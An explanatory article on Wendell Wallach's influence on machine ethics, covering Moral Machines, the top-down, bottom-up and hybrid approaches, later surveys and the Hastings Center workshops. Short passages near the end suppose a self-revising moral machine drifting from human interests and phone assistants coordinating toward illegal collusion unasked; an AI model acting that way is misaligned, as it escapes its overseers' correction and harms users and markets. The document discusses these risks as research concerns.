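# Wendell Wallach's influence on machine ethics

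## What Wallach and Allen proposed

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could take moral considerations into account in their choices and actions. The field draws on philosophy and computer science, and is also called machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. Wendell Wallach (born 1946) came to the field from outside academia, having run computer consulting companies in the 1980s and 1990s. He handed over his share in them in 2001 and then became a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He also taught seminars on robot ethics at Yale.

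Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), a book about building machines that can tell right from wrong. In a later talk, Wallach called it an early attempt to map what was then a new field. That work took about nine years, and Wallach was not involved at the start.

### The papers behind the book

The work began with a 2000 paper, "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", by Allen, the ethicist Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to recognise moral considerations and act on them, whether or not it is conscious or responsible. Allen said in a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that an AI journal had invited him to write about anything he liked. He had read a remark by an AI pioneer, whom he can no longer identify, that philosophers ought to tell engineers how to build machines that act ethically.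 When he looked for work on the question, he found very little.

Allen is a philosopher of mind, not an ethicist, so he brought in Varner. They began with the technical question of whether anyone could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. By Allen's account, they had already concluded that a machine would need both stated rules and learning. If he is right, the central idea of the later book predates Wallach's involvement.

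The three also proposed a "Moral Turing Test". A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with identifying details removed. If the judge identifies the machine more often than chance would predict, the machine fails. They acknowledged that behaving like a human may be too low a standard.

Wallach joined the work with the next paper, *Artificial Morality* (2005), which he wrote with Allen and Iva Smit, a consultant with a doctorate in organizational and health psychology. Its subtitle included the three labels "top-down, bottom-up, and hybrid", and later surveys took the scheme from there. Allen, Smit and Wallach set the field the modest goal of building machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and discussed how the test of success should differ with the strategy.

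A year later, the same three wrote *Why Machine Ethics?* for engineers (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). They based their argument on driverless trains and other systems already in use. Hundreds of engineers build such a system in separate modules, so no single person can foresee what it will do in a new situation. They concluded that the system itself has to assess its options. They also distinguished machine ethics, which is about what machines do, from computer ethics, which is about what people do with computers. The article is a case for having the field at all and contains little new theory.

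Wallach became first author on a 2008 paper with Allen and Smit about modelling human moral faculties. An early version is listed in the contents of a 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by the AAAI, the main American AI society (AAAI, 2005). The paper examines what role ethical theory should play in a machine's control architecture, the part of the design that determines what the machine does next, and discusses the merits and limits of top-down and bottom-up approaches. The book that followed was for a general audience and offered a framework for asking how much morality a given machine needs.

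### Two axes and three levels

The two axes of Wallach and Allen's framework are autonomy, meaning how far a machine acts without direct human oversight, and sensitivity to moral considerations. The clearest account of how they work is an interview with Allen in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), where he also warned that there are no sharp boundaries between the levels.

*Operational morality* is the lowest level. The machine works in a closed setting with few options, so its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and fix the acceptable response in advance. In effect, the designers make the moral decisions. The term seems to be Wallach's own. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, a solo paper submitted in 2005, Wallach (2007) traced the term to something he had written in 2003 and described operational morality as a stage that ordinary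 engineering concern for safety would grow into.

*Functional morality* is the middle level, at which a machine can notice and respond to moral features without being a full moral agent. Designers need it once machines move into open settings where nobody can list the situations beforehand. A machine can partly reach this level on one axis alone. Wallach and Allen credited an autopilot with some functional morality because it has a good deal of autonomy, even though it has very little sensitivity. Adult humans have *full moral agency*, the top level.

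The 2006 article uses a story to show why Allen and his colleagues cared about the middle. Allen had driven from Texas to California, and a fuel pump near the Pacific coast rejected his credit card. The card company's computer had classified a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious and flagged his account. Nobody at the company had made that decision, and the program had no way to consider how it might affect a driver. This hardly matters for a tank of fuel, but Allen and his colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system turned down a relative's life-saving operation.

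Wallach and Allen could use functional morality to work on such cases without first settling whether machines can be conscious. Scheessele (2018) later used the concept in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* as the minimum a machine must reach before people could have any moral obligation to it.

Critics objected to the autonomy axis. A reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argued that a framework that includes autonomy draws attention away from safer designs that do without it. Elevators, for example, are a kind of driverless train, but they raise no dilemmas about whom to run over because their shafts keep people off the track. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson made a related complaint, that Wallach and Allen should have looked at whole systems of people and machines. Allen later conceded in the Carnegie Council podcast that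 this was the one criticism the book had not dealt with.

The book's levels also had a rival. The philosopher James Moor had published a different sorting three years earlier. Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gave examples:

- An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar reduce the exploitation of children.
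- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, as a cash machine does when it checks the balance before paying out.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in many situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The two schemes agree on the highest level, and Moor also wanted researchers to aim one level below it. But Moor classified machines by how ethics gets into them, while Wallach and Allen classified them by how much freedom and sensitivity they have. The autopilot therefore has some functional morality in Wallach and Allen's scheme but is only an implicit ethical agent in Moor's. Moor's terms became widely used, and Wallach himself explained them in the later talk, saying they had become well entrenched in discussions of AI.

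### Why rules and learning each fall short

A top-down approach starts from moral rules or an ethical theory and turns them into instructions that the machine follows. The starting point might be the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. This approach is appealing because the machine's rules are explicit, so anyone can identify the rule behind a decision.

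Rules can conflict, however, as when one of Asimov's robots gets contradictory orders from two people. A single principle, such as utilitarianism's greatest good for the greatest number, avoids this problem but is hard to compute. In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) said the machine would have to know human psychology, the effects of its actions in the world, and whether its information was good enough to act on. Because the consequences of an act have no natural end, the calculation could go on indefinitely, which Allen called a "computational black hole". In their book, Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theorising was unworkable for real-time decisions.

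The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought Wallach and Allen had given up too early. Two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, had found that widely shared judgments about runaway-trolley cases fit the principle of double effect (roughly, that one may cause a harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it). They programmed that principle in logic, and their program could also output the reasons for its judgments. The objection seems fair for narrow problems. It is less clear that this approach helps with the general theories the book was about, because in a trolley case all the consequences are already listed.

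A bottom-up approach lets the machine acquire moral behaviour from examples, experience or simulated evolution. Such a machine can cope with new situations on limited information. But someone has to say what it should learn, and in the same lecture Wallach questioned how a programmer would specify the survival of the "most moral". Allen and colleagues worried that childhood, the one known process of moral training, does not reliably produce moral adults. Once a learning system is complex enough, it is also often unclear why it acted as it did.

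Part of their case against learning is dated because it described the technology of the time. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach wrote that existing algorithms fell far short of the learning seen in very young children. The objections about the goal and about opacity depend less on the state of the technology.

In an example with invented numbers, a patient refuses a dose of medicine from a care robot, which can either wait or call a nurse. Missing the dose carries a 5% chance of a harm weighted at 100, so the expected harm of waiting is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Calling the nurse causes a loss of privacy weighted at 8. Under a utility rule, the robot waits because 5 is less than 8. Under a duty to report every missed dose, it calls the nurse. Both are defensible top-down rules, and neither determines which should take priority.

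A model trained on 1,000 past decisions, most of which were "wait", also waits, and no one had to write a rule. With a rare drug for which a missed dose carries a 30% risk, the expected harm of waiting is now 30, but the model still waits because its training data included almost no such cases.

A hybrid approach combines stated principles with learned responses. Suppose the robot learns the risk of missing a dose of each drug, and follows a fixed principle that it always calls a nurse when the risk is above 10%. It waits in the first case and calls in the second. The utility rule would have given the same two answers if someone had supplied the right risks, but the hybrid can learn them from experience while keeping the limit visible to people. Someone still had to make the moral choice of setting the limit at 10%, which overruled the duty to report every missed dose. And for a rare drug,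 the robot may have too little data to learn that the risk is 30%.

### The authors' own hybrid

Allen described the hybrid he and Wallach proposed as virtue-based because it has something in common with Aristotle's view that good character comes from training. A trained layer reacts quickly and mostly well. A slower process then evaluates what happened using principles, and either retrains the reactions or revises the principles. Allen's example was the rule "never borrow a tool without asking", which a good agent should usually follow while recognizing when breaking it is acceptable or even required.

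He compared this with roboticist Ronald Arkin's work on military robots. Arkin's design includes an "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints after it has broken a rule. But Arkin treated the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed, while Allen wanted them open to revision. Allen admitted that this was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the whole project becomes science fiction.

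Wallach, Franklin and Allen published the most detailed version a year after the book, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010). They tried to show how moral decisions could run on LIDA, a model of human cognition that the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group developed at the University of Memphis. LIDA builds on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, in which many specialised processes run side by side and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the others. A LIDA agent repeats this in overlapping cycles of roughly 300 milliseconds and selects an action in each.

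Most of its choices are bottom-up. Feelings, each with a positive or negative value, attach to objects and situations and make particular actions more or less likely. Deliberation takes many cycles, and the authors worked through the example of an employee who feels the urge to copy the office's Photoshop onto a home computer.

1. A small process called a proposer brings the idea to attention, and a timer starts.
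2. Copying has an association with stealing, and this calls up the rule against stealing from memory. An objector process brings the objection to attention, which stops and resets the timer.
3. A supporter ("I'd use it for work") starts the timer again.
4. If the timer runs out with no new objection, the agent will normally act on the proposal.

Each restart allows a little less time, and ideas lose force each time they come to attention, so the agent is unlikely to deliberate forever. The rule can also become a habit. After enough similar cases, the agent learns "don't copy software without a licence" as a separate category associated with bad feelings, and the temptation no longer becomes a proposal. Wallach and colleagues had said that any hybrid must specify how its two halves interact, and their model does this by turning a top-down rule into a bottom-up reaction through practice.

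A rule wins in LIDA by being strongly activated, so a strong enough proposal will eventually outlast a weak objection, even a sound one. Wallach, Allen and Franklin acknowledged that the model is morally neutral, and that a LIDA agent might well follow its impulses without considering anyone else's needs. They had also not yet designed the processes that would pick out morally relevant information. Parts of LIDA were running by 2010, and an earlier program, IDA, had found new postings for US sailors, but nobody had built or tested a moral agent on LIDA. The paper is best read as a careful design, and much of the machinery in it is Franklin's.

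The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the book had not given enough reason for machines to copy human morality. The reviewer argued that a robot is expendable, so it can't appeal to self-defence as a soldier can, and that people's experience with dogs may be a better guide to limited moral agents than the full human model.

### What the two authors disagreed about

Wallach and Allen wrote the book by consensus and left out a real disagreement between them. Allen is a functionalist. He thinks, roughly, that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of, so a moral machine should be possible in principle. Wallach doubted that anyone could give a computer some of the higher capacities that refined moral judgment draws on. In the Carnegie Council podcast, he called their silence on this "perhaps one of the greatest failings" of the book. Allen said a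 number of readers had told him they wished the two had argued it out in print.

In the 2006 article, the three authors acknowledged that they disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. In the 2010 interview, Allen said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots that could do anything a person can. But in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he said he was sceptical of the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence.

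Wallach's own position is clearest in what he wrote alone. His 2009 article names "supra-rational" faculties, rather than "hybrid", as the third category alongside top-down and bottom-up. These faculties include emotions, consciousness, social skill and having a body in the world. Wallach thought a moral machine would have to combine all of them with rules and learning, and he allowed that human moral judgment might rest on something essential that no machine can simulate. He and Allen could both accept functional morality as a level because a machine can reach it whichever of them is right.

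## How later research used the three approaches

The reviewer of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concentrated on the book's framework, because a framework proposed early in a field's life can strongly shape later work. The reviewer's example was Asimov's three laws, which Asimov designed to generate stories but which people often take for ideal rules for real machines. Engineers have since programmed several robots to follow them. Dennis and Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, described using the laws as a test code for a robot "despite their obvious shortcomings" in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). A framework can spread because it is already familiar, so the spread of Wallach and Allen's three approaches doesn't by itself show that they divide the field well.

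### A survey of 49 papers

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), by Tolmeijer, Kneer and three colleagues at the University of Zürich, provides the best evidence of how far the three-way scheme spread. The researchers searched eight library databases for "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality", and kept 37 of roughly 700 results. They then followed up related work, and other papers by the same first authors, until they found nothing new. They ended with 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines.

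Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers that focused mainly on ethics and either implemented a system or described one in enough detail for someone else to build it. They left out purely theoretical work and whole books, which excluded *Moral Machines* itself. They revised their categories after trying them on a third of the papers, and two computer scientists then judged which approach each system took. The team sent the results to 45 authors whose systems had been classified. Of the 18 who replied, 6 agreed and 12 suggested changes, mostly minor.

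Their classification table has 50 entries, because one paper describes two programs. It lists 30 as top-down (60%), 7 as bottom-up (14%) and 13 as hybrid (26%). The text gives the hybrid share as a little less than 25%. A single medical system, which is hybrid in the table but top-down in the appendix, may explain the difference. Counting it as top-down would leave 12 hybrids, or 24%.

These figures probably understate bottom-up work. Wallach and Allen counted simulated evolution as a bottom-up method, but Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded simulations in which ethics emerges, unless someone had validated the result. They looked only for systems with an explicit ethical component, which favours stated rules, and they finished before most of the research on morality in language models.

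Tolmeijer and colleagues called the 2005 scheme the "most influential and widely referenced" way of sorting how machines implement ethics. They gave no citation counts, so this is best read as their judgment after reviewing the literature. They preferred the scheme because it was an early high-level classification, and because they thought later ones either mixed up ethical theory with technique or added something that didn't fit. Bonnemains and colleagues, for example, had proposed a fourth category for machines with their own personal values. Tolmeijer and colleagues objected that such differences can occur under any of the three approaches, since programmers can give two machines different rules and two learning machines can learn different ones. They instead treated whether a machine has personal values as a separate yes-or-no question.

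The three-approach scheme had a fairly small place in Tolmeijer and colleagues' taxonomy, as one of five features in one of three dimensions. The other two dimensions covered ethical theory and technology. Tolmeijer and colleagues mentioned Wallach and Allen's two axes, autonomy and moral sensitivity, in only one sentence and decided not to classify machines by agency or autonomy, partly because the people building the systems rarely discussed either.

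Later researchers adopted the names of the three approaches, but most did not follow the advice that came with them. Allen, Smit and Wallach had argued for hybrids, and Wallach and Allen later proposed one based on virtue. Among the 49 papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified, top-down systems outnumbered hybrids by more than two to one, and no system relied on virtue ethics alone. The 49 include the 2010 paper on LIDA by Wallach, Franklin and Allen. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed it as a hybrid, could not determine which ethical theory it used, and found no evaluation of it.

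### Organising the literature or guiding the design

Four papers that use the scheme show little sign that researchers built anything differently because of it. Such a change would be stronger evidence of influence than a sentence citing the scheme in a literature review.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, by Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), is the clearest example of a paper that uses the three approaches only in its literature review. The researchers called the type of approach probably the most discussed property in machine ethics, and used the three labels to sort earlier systems and list their weaknesses. They then presented two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM. In their simulation, each agent manages a building's electricity and decides how much to consume, buy or share. The agents learn from rewards for goals such as fairness between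 buildings and avoiding over-consumption. The researchers changed the reward after 2,000 steps and again after 6,000 to imitate changing social morals. In a small neighbourhood with a full year of energy needs, QSOM scored 0.89 on average, against 0.77 for DDPG, a well-known learning algorithm.

Chaput and colleagues said they had set out to solve the problems of continuous quantities, adaptation to change, and learning alongside other agents. None of these is a choice between top-down and bottom-up approaches. That distinction did help them describe the adaptation problem, since fixed rules can't adjust and earlier learning systems would need retraining. But they quoted another researcher, Vivek Nallur, for the idea that a long-lived system must keep adapting.

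In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from a week-long Dagstuhl seminar of philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explained Wallach and Allen's division and then replaced it with one based on the kind of AI involved. They separated "symbolic" methods, such as logical rules, from "soft" methods, such as machine learning. They took Wallach and Allen's hybrid to be a machine that starts with rules or values and modifies them. Their own hybrid combines symbolic and soft techniques, whether or not its values ever change.

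In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Several sets of swaps may give the same number of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to use the public's moral judgments to break such ties.

1. They asked 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count and which ought not to. They kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health.
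2. Two versions of each fact gave eight patient profiles. Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices.
3. A statistical model gave each profile a score *p*, so that the chance of people choosing profile *i* over profile *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the healthier one 1 / 1.236, or about 81%, of the time.
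4. The algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, and only then uses the scores to choose among the solutions that reach it.

In simulations, the usual algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The new algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Using evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same result, so the ranking mattered much more than the exact scores.

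Freedman and colleagues called their system a "concrete proof-of-concept of a hybrid approach to artificial morality" and cited both the 2005 paper and the book. But they brought up the scheme only in the discussion, after the method and the results. They treated the list of morally relevant facts as a small amount of theory that constrains the learning, although the list came from a survey. The rule that no preference may reduce the number of transplants looks more like a top-down principle, but they adopted it for the practical reason that they had never asked people to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. They may have had the scheme in mind from the start, since some of them had argued in 2017 for combining the approaches, but the paper reads more as if they recognised their system as a hybrid afterwards.

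Dennis and Fisher made more use of the scheme, asking how anyone could verify that a machine reasons ethically. The answer depends partly on the approach. Top-down systems are generally easier to check because computer scientists have long verified programs that manipulate symbols. The same methods work on a hybrid's rules if it learns them in explicit form. With purely bottom-up systems, verifiers have to make strong assumptions about probabilities or rely on testing. Dennis and Fisher also imagined a hybrid that learns its users' values, writes them down as symbols, and keeps rechecking itself against standard scenarios.

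They use their main example to warn about the top-down approach. They had programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which the Notre Dame reviewer thought showed the promise of top-down engineering. In the example, there is a fire at night. People need light to get out, so the house should turn on the lights and tell them to evacuate. Safety is worth +10 and the electricity for the lights costs -1, for a total of +9. But the principle forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was the means of escape, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

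Although the rules were explicit and the example was small, its designers had not foreseen the problem. The system's developers could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety. The episode weakens the reviewer's case, as well as a common argument for the top-down approach, that people can look at the stated rules and approve them.

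These uses are also less independent than they look, since Dennis and Fisher both co-wrote the 2017 position paper. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethics consists of clusters of scholars who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other clusters. People working on organ allocation, electricity grids and formal verification share few methods, yet they all used the same three labels.

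### Sorting the same system differently

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, is the best test of whether people use this shared vocabulary in the same way. It takes cases in which ethicists have said which of two actions is better. Each action has whole-number ratings for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. The program works out a general principle in logical form from these cases and can apply it to new ones.

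Charisi and colleagues gave GenEth as an example of machine learning, which they matched with the bottom-up approach, and Chaput and colleagues called GenEth itself bottom-up. But Tolmeijer and colleagues called it a hybrid. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) listed six systems as bottom-up, all of which Tolmeijer and colleagues had put in other categories.

| System | What it does | Tolmeijer and colleagues | Badea |
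|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Learns principles from ethicists' judgments | Hybrid | Bottom-up |
| W.D. | Weighs several duties against one another | Hybrid | Bottom-up |
| MedEthEx | Advises on medical ethics after training by experts | Hybrid | Bottom-up |
| EthEl | Oversees patients' medication | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Truth-Teller | Compares cases about telling the truth | Top-down | Bottom-up |
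| Sirocco | Finds past cases and rules relevant to an engineering dilemma | Top-down | Bottom-up |

Most of these disagreements seem to come from the scheme itself, which does not separate the source of a machine's norms from the technique it uses to apply them. GenEth sounds bottom-up because its norms come from experts' judgments about cases, but it also looks top-down because people chose the features in advance and the result is an explicit rule. QSOM is the reverse, since its agents learn their behaviour by trial and error but its designers wrote the formulas that define what counts as fair. Truth-Teller and Sirocco work from past cases, which Badea apparently took as learning from examples, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues treated reasoning from cases as a typically top-down technique.

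Some of the labels in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey are puzzling. They classified a theorem prover that checks systems of norms for consistency as bottom-up, and neural networks trained on example cases as hybrid. They also used "hybrid" in a second sense, for machines that combine ethical theories, such as duties with consequences. Their tables list 12 systems of this second kind, only 6 of which also combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. They expressed surprise at how few researchers had answered the 2005 call for hybrids, but they were discussing combinations of theories rather than combinations of rules with learning.

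An argument can also rely too heavily on the labels. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argued that machines that infer their moral principles bottom-up cannot be moral agents. The argument is based on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Passamonti concluded that nobody can guarantee that such a machine will always reach a moral decision, and that moral agency requires this guarantee.

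But the halting problem applies to programs in general, so it gives no reason to single out machines that learned their principles. A designer can still build a particular machine that always stops, for example by giving it a time limit. The timer in the LIDA model is an attempt at something similar. Passamonti also complains that people can't foresee how a system trained on data will behave in new situations. That complaint does apply especially to bottom-up machines, and Allen and colleagues had already made much the same one about learning systems.

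### People and machines as one system

Deborah Johnson objected that Wallach and Allen should have looked at whole systems of people and machines. Her objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to use the labels, because all three approaches are ways of putting ethics into a machine.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concluded that who holds responsibility can determine what engineers should build. When Los Angeles put robotic arms on its rubbish trucks, the driver gained a powerful new tool, and the city eliminated the other crew member, who might have watched how the driver used it. Improving the arm's own decisions would not replace that person. The reviewer's other example was data recorders, which at the time were increasingly common in trucks but rare in private cars. A company that owns a fleet may want a record of what its drivers did, while private owners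 have little interest in collecting evidence against themselves.

Wallach and Allen had written that addressing accountability after the fact does not solve the main technical problem, which is to build machines that can assess their effects on others. Both positions can be right, because a well-designed institution will not determine what a care robot does in the next second, but it may determine whether the robot should be deciding at all. The reviewer pointed out that surgical robots work in a field with strict ethical constraints because a surgeon controls them in real time.

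Research had moved somewhat in this direction by 2020. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggested that a machine could support a person's ethical decision instead of making its own, by summarising the data, interpreting it, or proposing an action. They cited Etzioni's argument that people should treat smart machines as partners, and called for more research on how people and machines could work together. They didn't credit Johnson with the idea, so they may have reached it independently.

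### Who founded the field

The Andersons have at least as good a claim as Wallach and Allen to have founded machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues took their definition of the field from a 2004 paper by the Andersons, and Chaput and colleagues took theirs from a book that the Andersons edited in 2011. The Andersons also built systems, including two described in their 2004 paper. Jeremy picks the action with the highest total utility, following Bentham, and W.D. is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. The survey's 50 entries include five by the Andersons (Jeremy, W.D., MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth) and one by Wallach and Allen, which nobody had built.

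The Andersons also evaluated GenEth with an "Ethical Turing Test", which a system passes if it performs as an ethical expert would. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed their Moral Turing Test 14 years before GenEth. The names are similar, but both come from Turing's test, and the earlier moral test compared machines with ordinary people instead of experts.

However, Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, reported the roboticist Alan Winfield's view that Allen and colleagues established the field by introducing the concept of an artificial moral agent and identifying the three approaches. Winfield had co-written the 2017 position paper, which named no founder and cited Moor, Allen, Wallach and the Andersons together.

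Even by Winfield's account, Wallach's share of the credit is smaller than it first appears, because the term predates his involvement and Allen and Smit share credit for the three approaches with him.

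## Teaching, workshops and World Economic Forum roles

Wallach taught undergraduate seminars on robot ethics at Yale in 2004 and 2005, around the time that he, Allen and Smit published the three-way scheme. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Professor Wendell Wallach*, says he designed "the first course anywhere" on machine ethics, but it doesn't look carefully checked. It lists *Moral Machines* among his finished works, yet says he is still writing *Machine Morality* for MIT Press, apparently an earlier title for the same book.

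A related honors seminar, *Subhuman, Superhuman, Robot* (2002), came before Wallach's course and covered what it would take for a robot to be a person and whether a robot can have rights. Those questions are mostly about what people owe to robots, so Wallach's course may still have been the first on how robots should act.

Wallach also chaired technology and ethics studies at Yale's bioethics center from 2005, for eleven years according to the OECD profile *Wendell Wallach*. This gave him a long-running base at a university, but a study group and two undergraduate seminars don't produce new researchers the way a doctoral programme does.

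Syllabuses that assign *Moral Machines* or the 2005 paper are hard to find, including for 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how much other people teach from them. At least one other course, a one-credit seminar on robot ethics in autumn 2016, covered top-down and bottom-up approaches, but the lecturer could have picked up the terms from any of the surveys that repeat them.

Wallach also edited an eight-volume *Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies*, and co-edited its volume on machine ethics and robot ethics with the philosopher Peter Asaro. Routledge published the set in winter 2017, according to the OECD's *The human future*, though other biographies date it to 2016. Anthology editors help choose which papers newcomers read first. The Andersons had already collected work on machine ethics in a book they edited in 2011.

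### The Hastings Center workshops

In January 2015, Wallach attended a meeting on AI safety in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He noticed that few people there worked on machine ethics, engineering ethics or the management of complex systems. He and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Bart Selman proposed a series of workshops to bring these groups together, and Gary Marchant, a law professor, joined them as a fourth co-chair. The institute's grant record, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, lists Wallach as the primary investigator and $180,000 as the recommended amount. YaleNews (2016) described it as a grant from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million to the institute for AI safety research.

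The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that Wallach advised, ran three two-day workshops with 20 to 25 people at each. Wallach's draft final report for the project, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, dates the start of the series to the fall of 2015, but his conference slides, *Silo-Busting* (2017), list an April 2016 workshop first.

The project listed 50 participants. Allen, Arkin and the logician Selmer Bringsjord came from machine ethics. Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andrew Critch of Berkeley worked on the safety of advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also took part. So did Deborah Johnson, who had complained that Wallach and Allen had looked at machines in isolation. The Andersons are not on the list, a notable gap in a project meant to represent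 machine ethics.

Much of the discussion was about value alignment, Russell and others' term for keeping an AI system's goals in line with human values. Wallach acknowledged that when they first proposed it, few AI researchers knew machine ethics existed. He hoped that progress in machine learning had made a bottom-up moral machine feasible, and that AI researchers and ethicists might work on it together. By his account, the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted they had much to offer, and the ethicists thought the AI researchers somewhat naive.

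Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who took part, described the dispute in an essay for the final report. The alignment researchers favoured inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers their goals. The ethicists pointed out that a lot of human behaviour is neither safe nor ethical, so it matters greatly whom the system watches. They also doubted that anyone could turn a value such as autonomy into a preference to maximise. People usually respect autonomy even when it reduces safety, since otherwise anyone could be confined for their own protection. But they also accept seat-belt laws, and there is no fixed rule a machine could use to decide when safety should come first.

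The alignment researchers answered that misreading what people want was the problem they were trying to solve. They also thought a hybrid might be dangerous, because a machine with its own ethical intelligence could revise its ethics and drift away from human interests. This is a serious objection to Allen's version in particular, since he wanted the machine's principles to be open to revision.

Vallor thought that learning from behaviour could make rule-based systems less rigid, and that ethicists could help alignment researchers write reward functions that take more account of context.

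The third workshop used a case study about digital assistants in phones. An assistant that learns its owner's preferences and acts on them might do something illegal or immoral that nobody asked for. Assistants that can arrange meetings with one another might later coordinate share purchases, which could come close to illegal collusion. Wallach and his co-authors had warned engineers in 2006 about this kind of unforeseen behaviour.

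Participants were also divided over how much to worry about superintelligence. Russell asked one workshop whether even a 10% chance of it within fifty years would be enough reason to start safety work now, and everyone there agreed not to dismiss the possibility. They largely left unemployment, autonomous weapons and explicitly legal questions to other groups.

### What came of the workshops

Three recommendations came out of the project:

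- Companies, governments and research laboratories should hold an international congress on AI governance by November 2019.
- Universities and funders should support people who can work across AI, social science and ethics, and should fund as many approaches to value alignment and moral machines as possible.
- Funders should pay for detailed studies of AI in single sectors, starting with health care.

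Wallach, Russell, Selman and two other participants presented the findings at a public Carnegie Council event in New York, *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Only the second recommendation is about machine ethics, and Wallach put most of his later effort into the first. He co-led the planned congress, ICGAI, whose advisers included Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The organisers missed the 2019 date and rescheduled it for April 2020 in Prague. The pandemic then forced them online, and the Carnegie Council hosted the meetings in 2021.

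The idea behind the congress came from Wallach's work with Marchant on law and policy. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) returned to their 2015 proposal for "governance coordinating committees". Such a committee would track the many bodies writing rules for a new technology and look for gaps between them. Marchant compared it to the conductor of an orchestra. In the version the workshops discussed, machine ethics is one technical tool alongside laws, voluntary standards and companies' own rules. This connects the two halves of Wallach's career, but only weakly, because the committee would work the same way if nobody ever built a moral machine.

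Wallach credited the workshops with a seminal role in creating a community of researchers on AI safety and ethics. His evidence was the later careers of a few participants, though he also wrote that the workshops' role in the field's development was "impossible to measure".

Francesca Rossi of IBM attended all three workshops and helped to found a conference on AI, ethics and society, which had 62 papers at its first meeting in 2018. She might well have helped to found it without the workshops. John Havens said he had learned a great deal at the first workshop, but he was already running an ethics initiative at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, when he attended. The initiative grew to more than 1,000 people and led to 14 working groups on standards.

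Wallach's most specific and most modest claim is that guidelines on children and AI from the third workshop helped to inspire a joint project of UNICEF and the World Economic Forum. Erica Kochi and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who set up the project, had each attended one of the workshops. This is a plausible route into policy, but the project concerns how companies and governments should treat children, and it doesn't obviously draw on the three approaches.

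The workshops may have influenced research through one participant, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University. He co-wrote the kidney-exchange paper that cited Wallach and Allen and called its system a hybrid, but he could just as easily have found the idea of a hybrid system in the literature.

### Two Forum councils

According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Wallach co-chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Technology, Values and Policy from 2016 to 2018. The Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, confirms the title in its biography, *Wendell Wallach*, but gives no dates.

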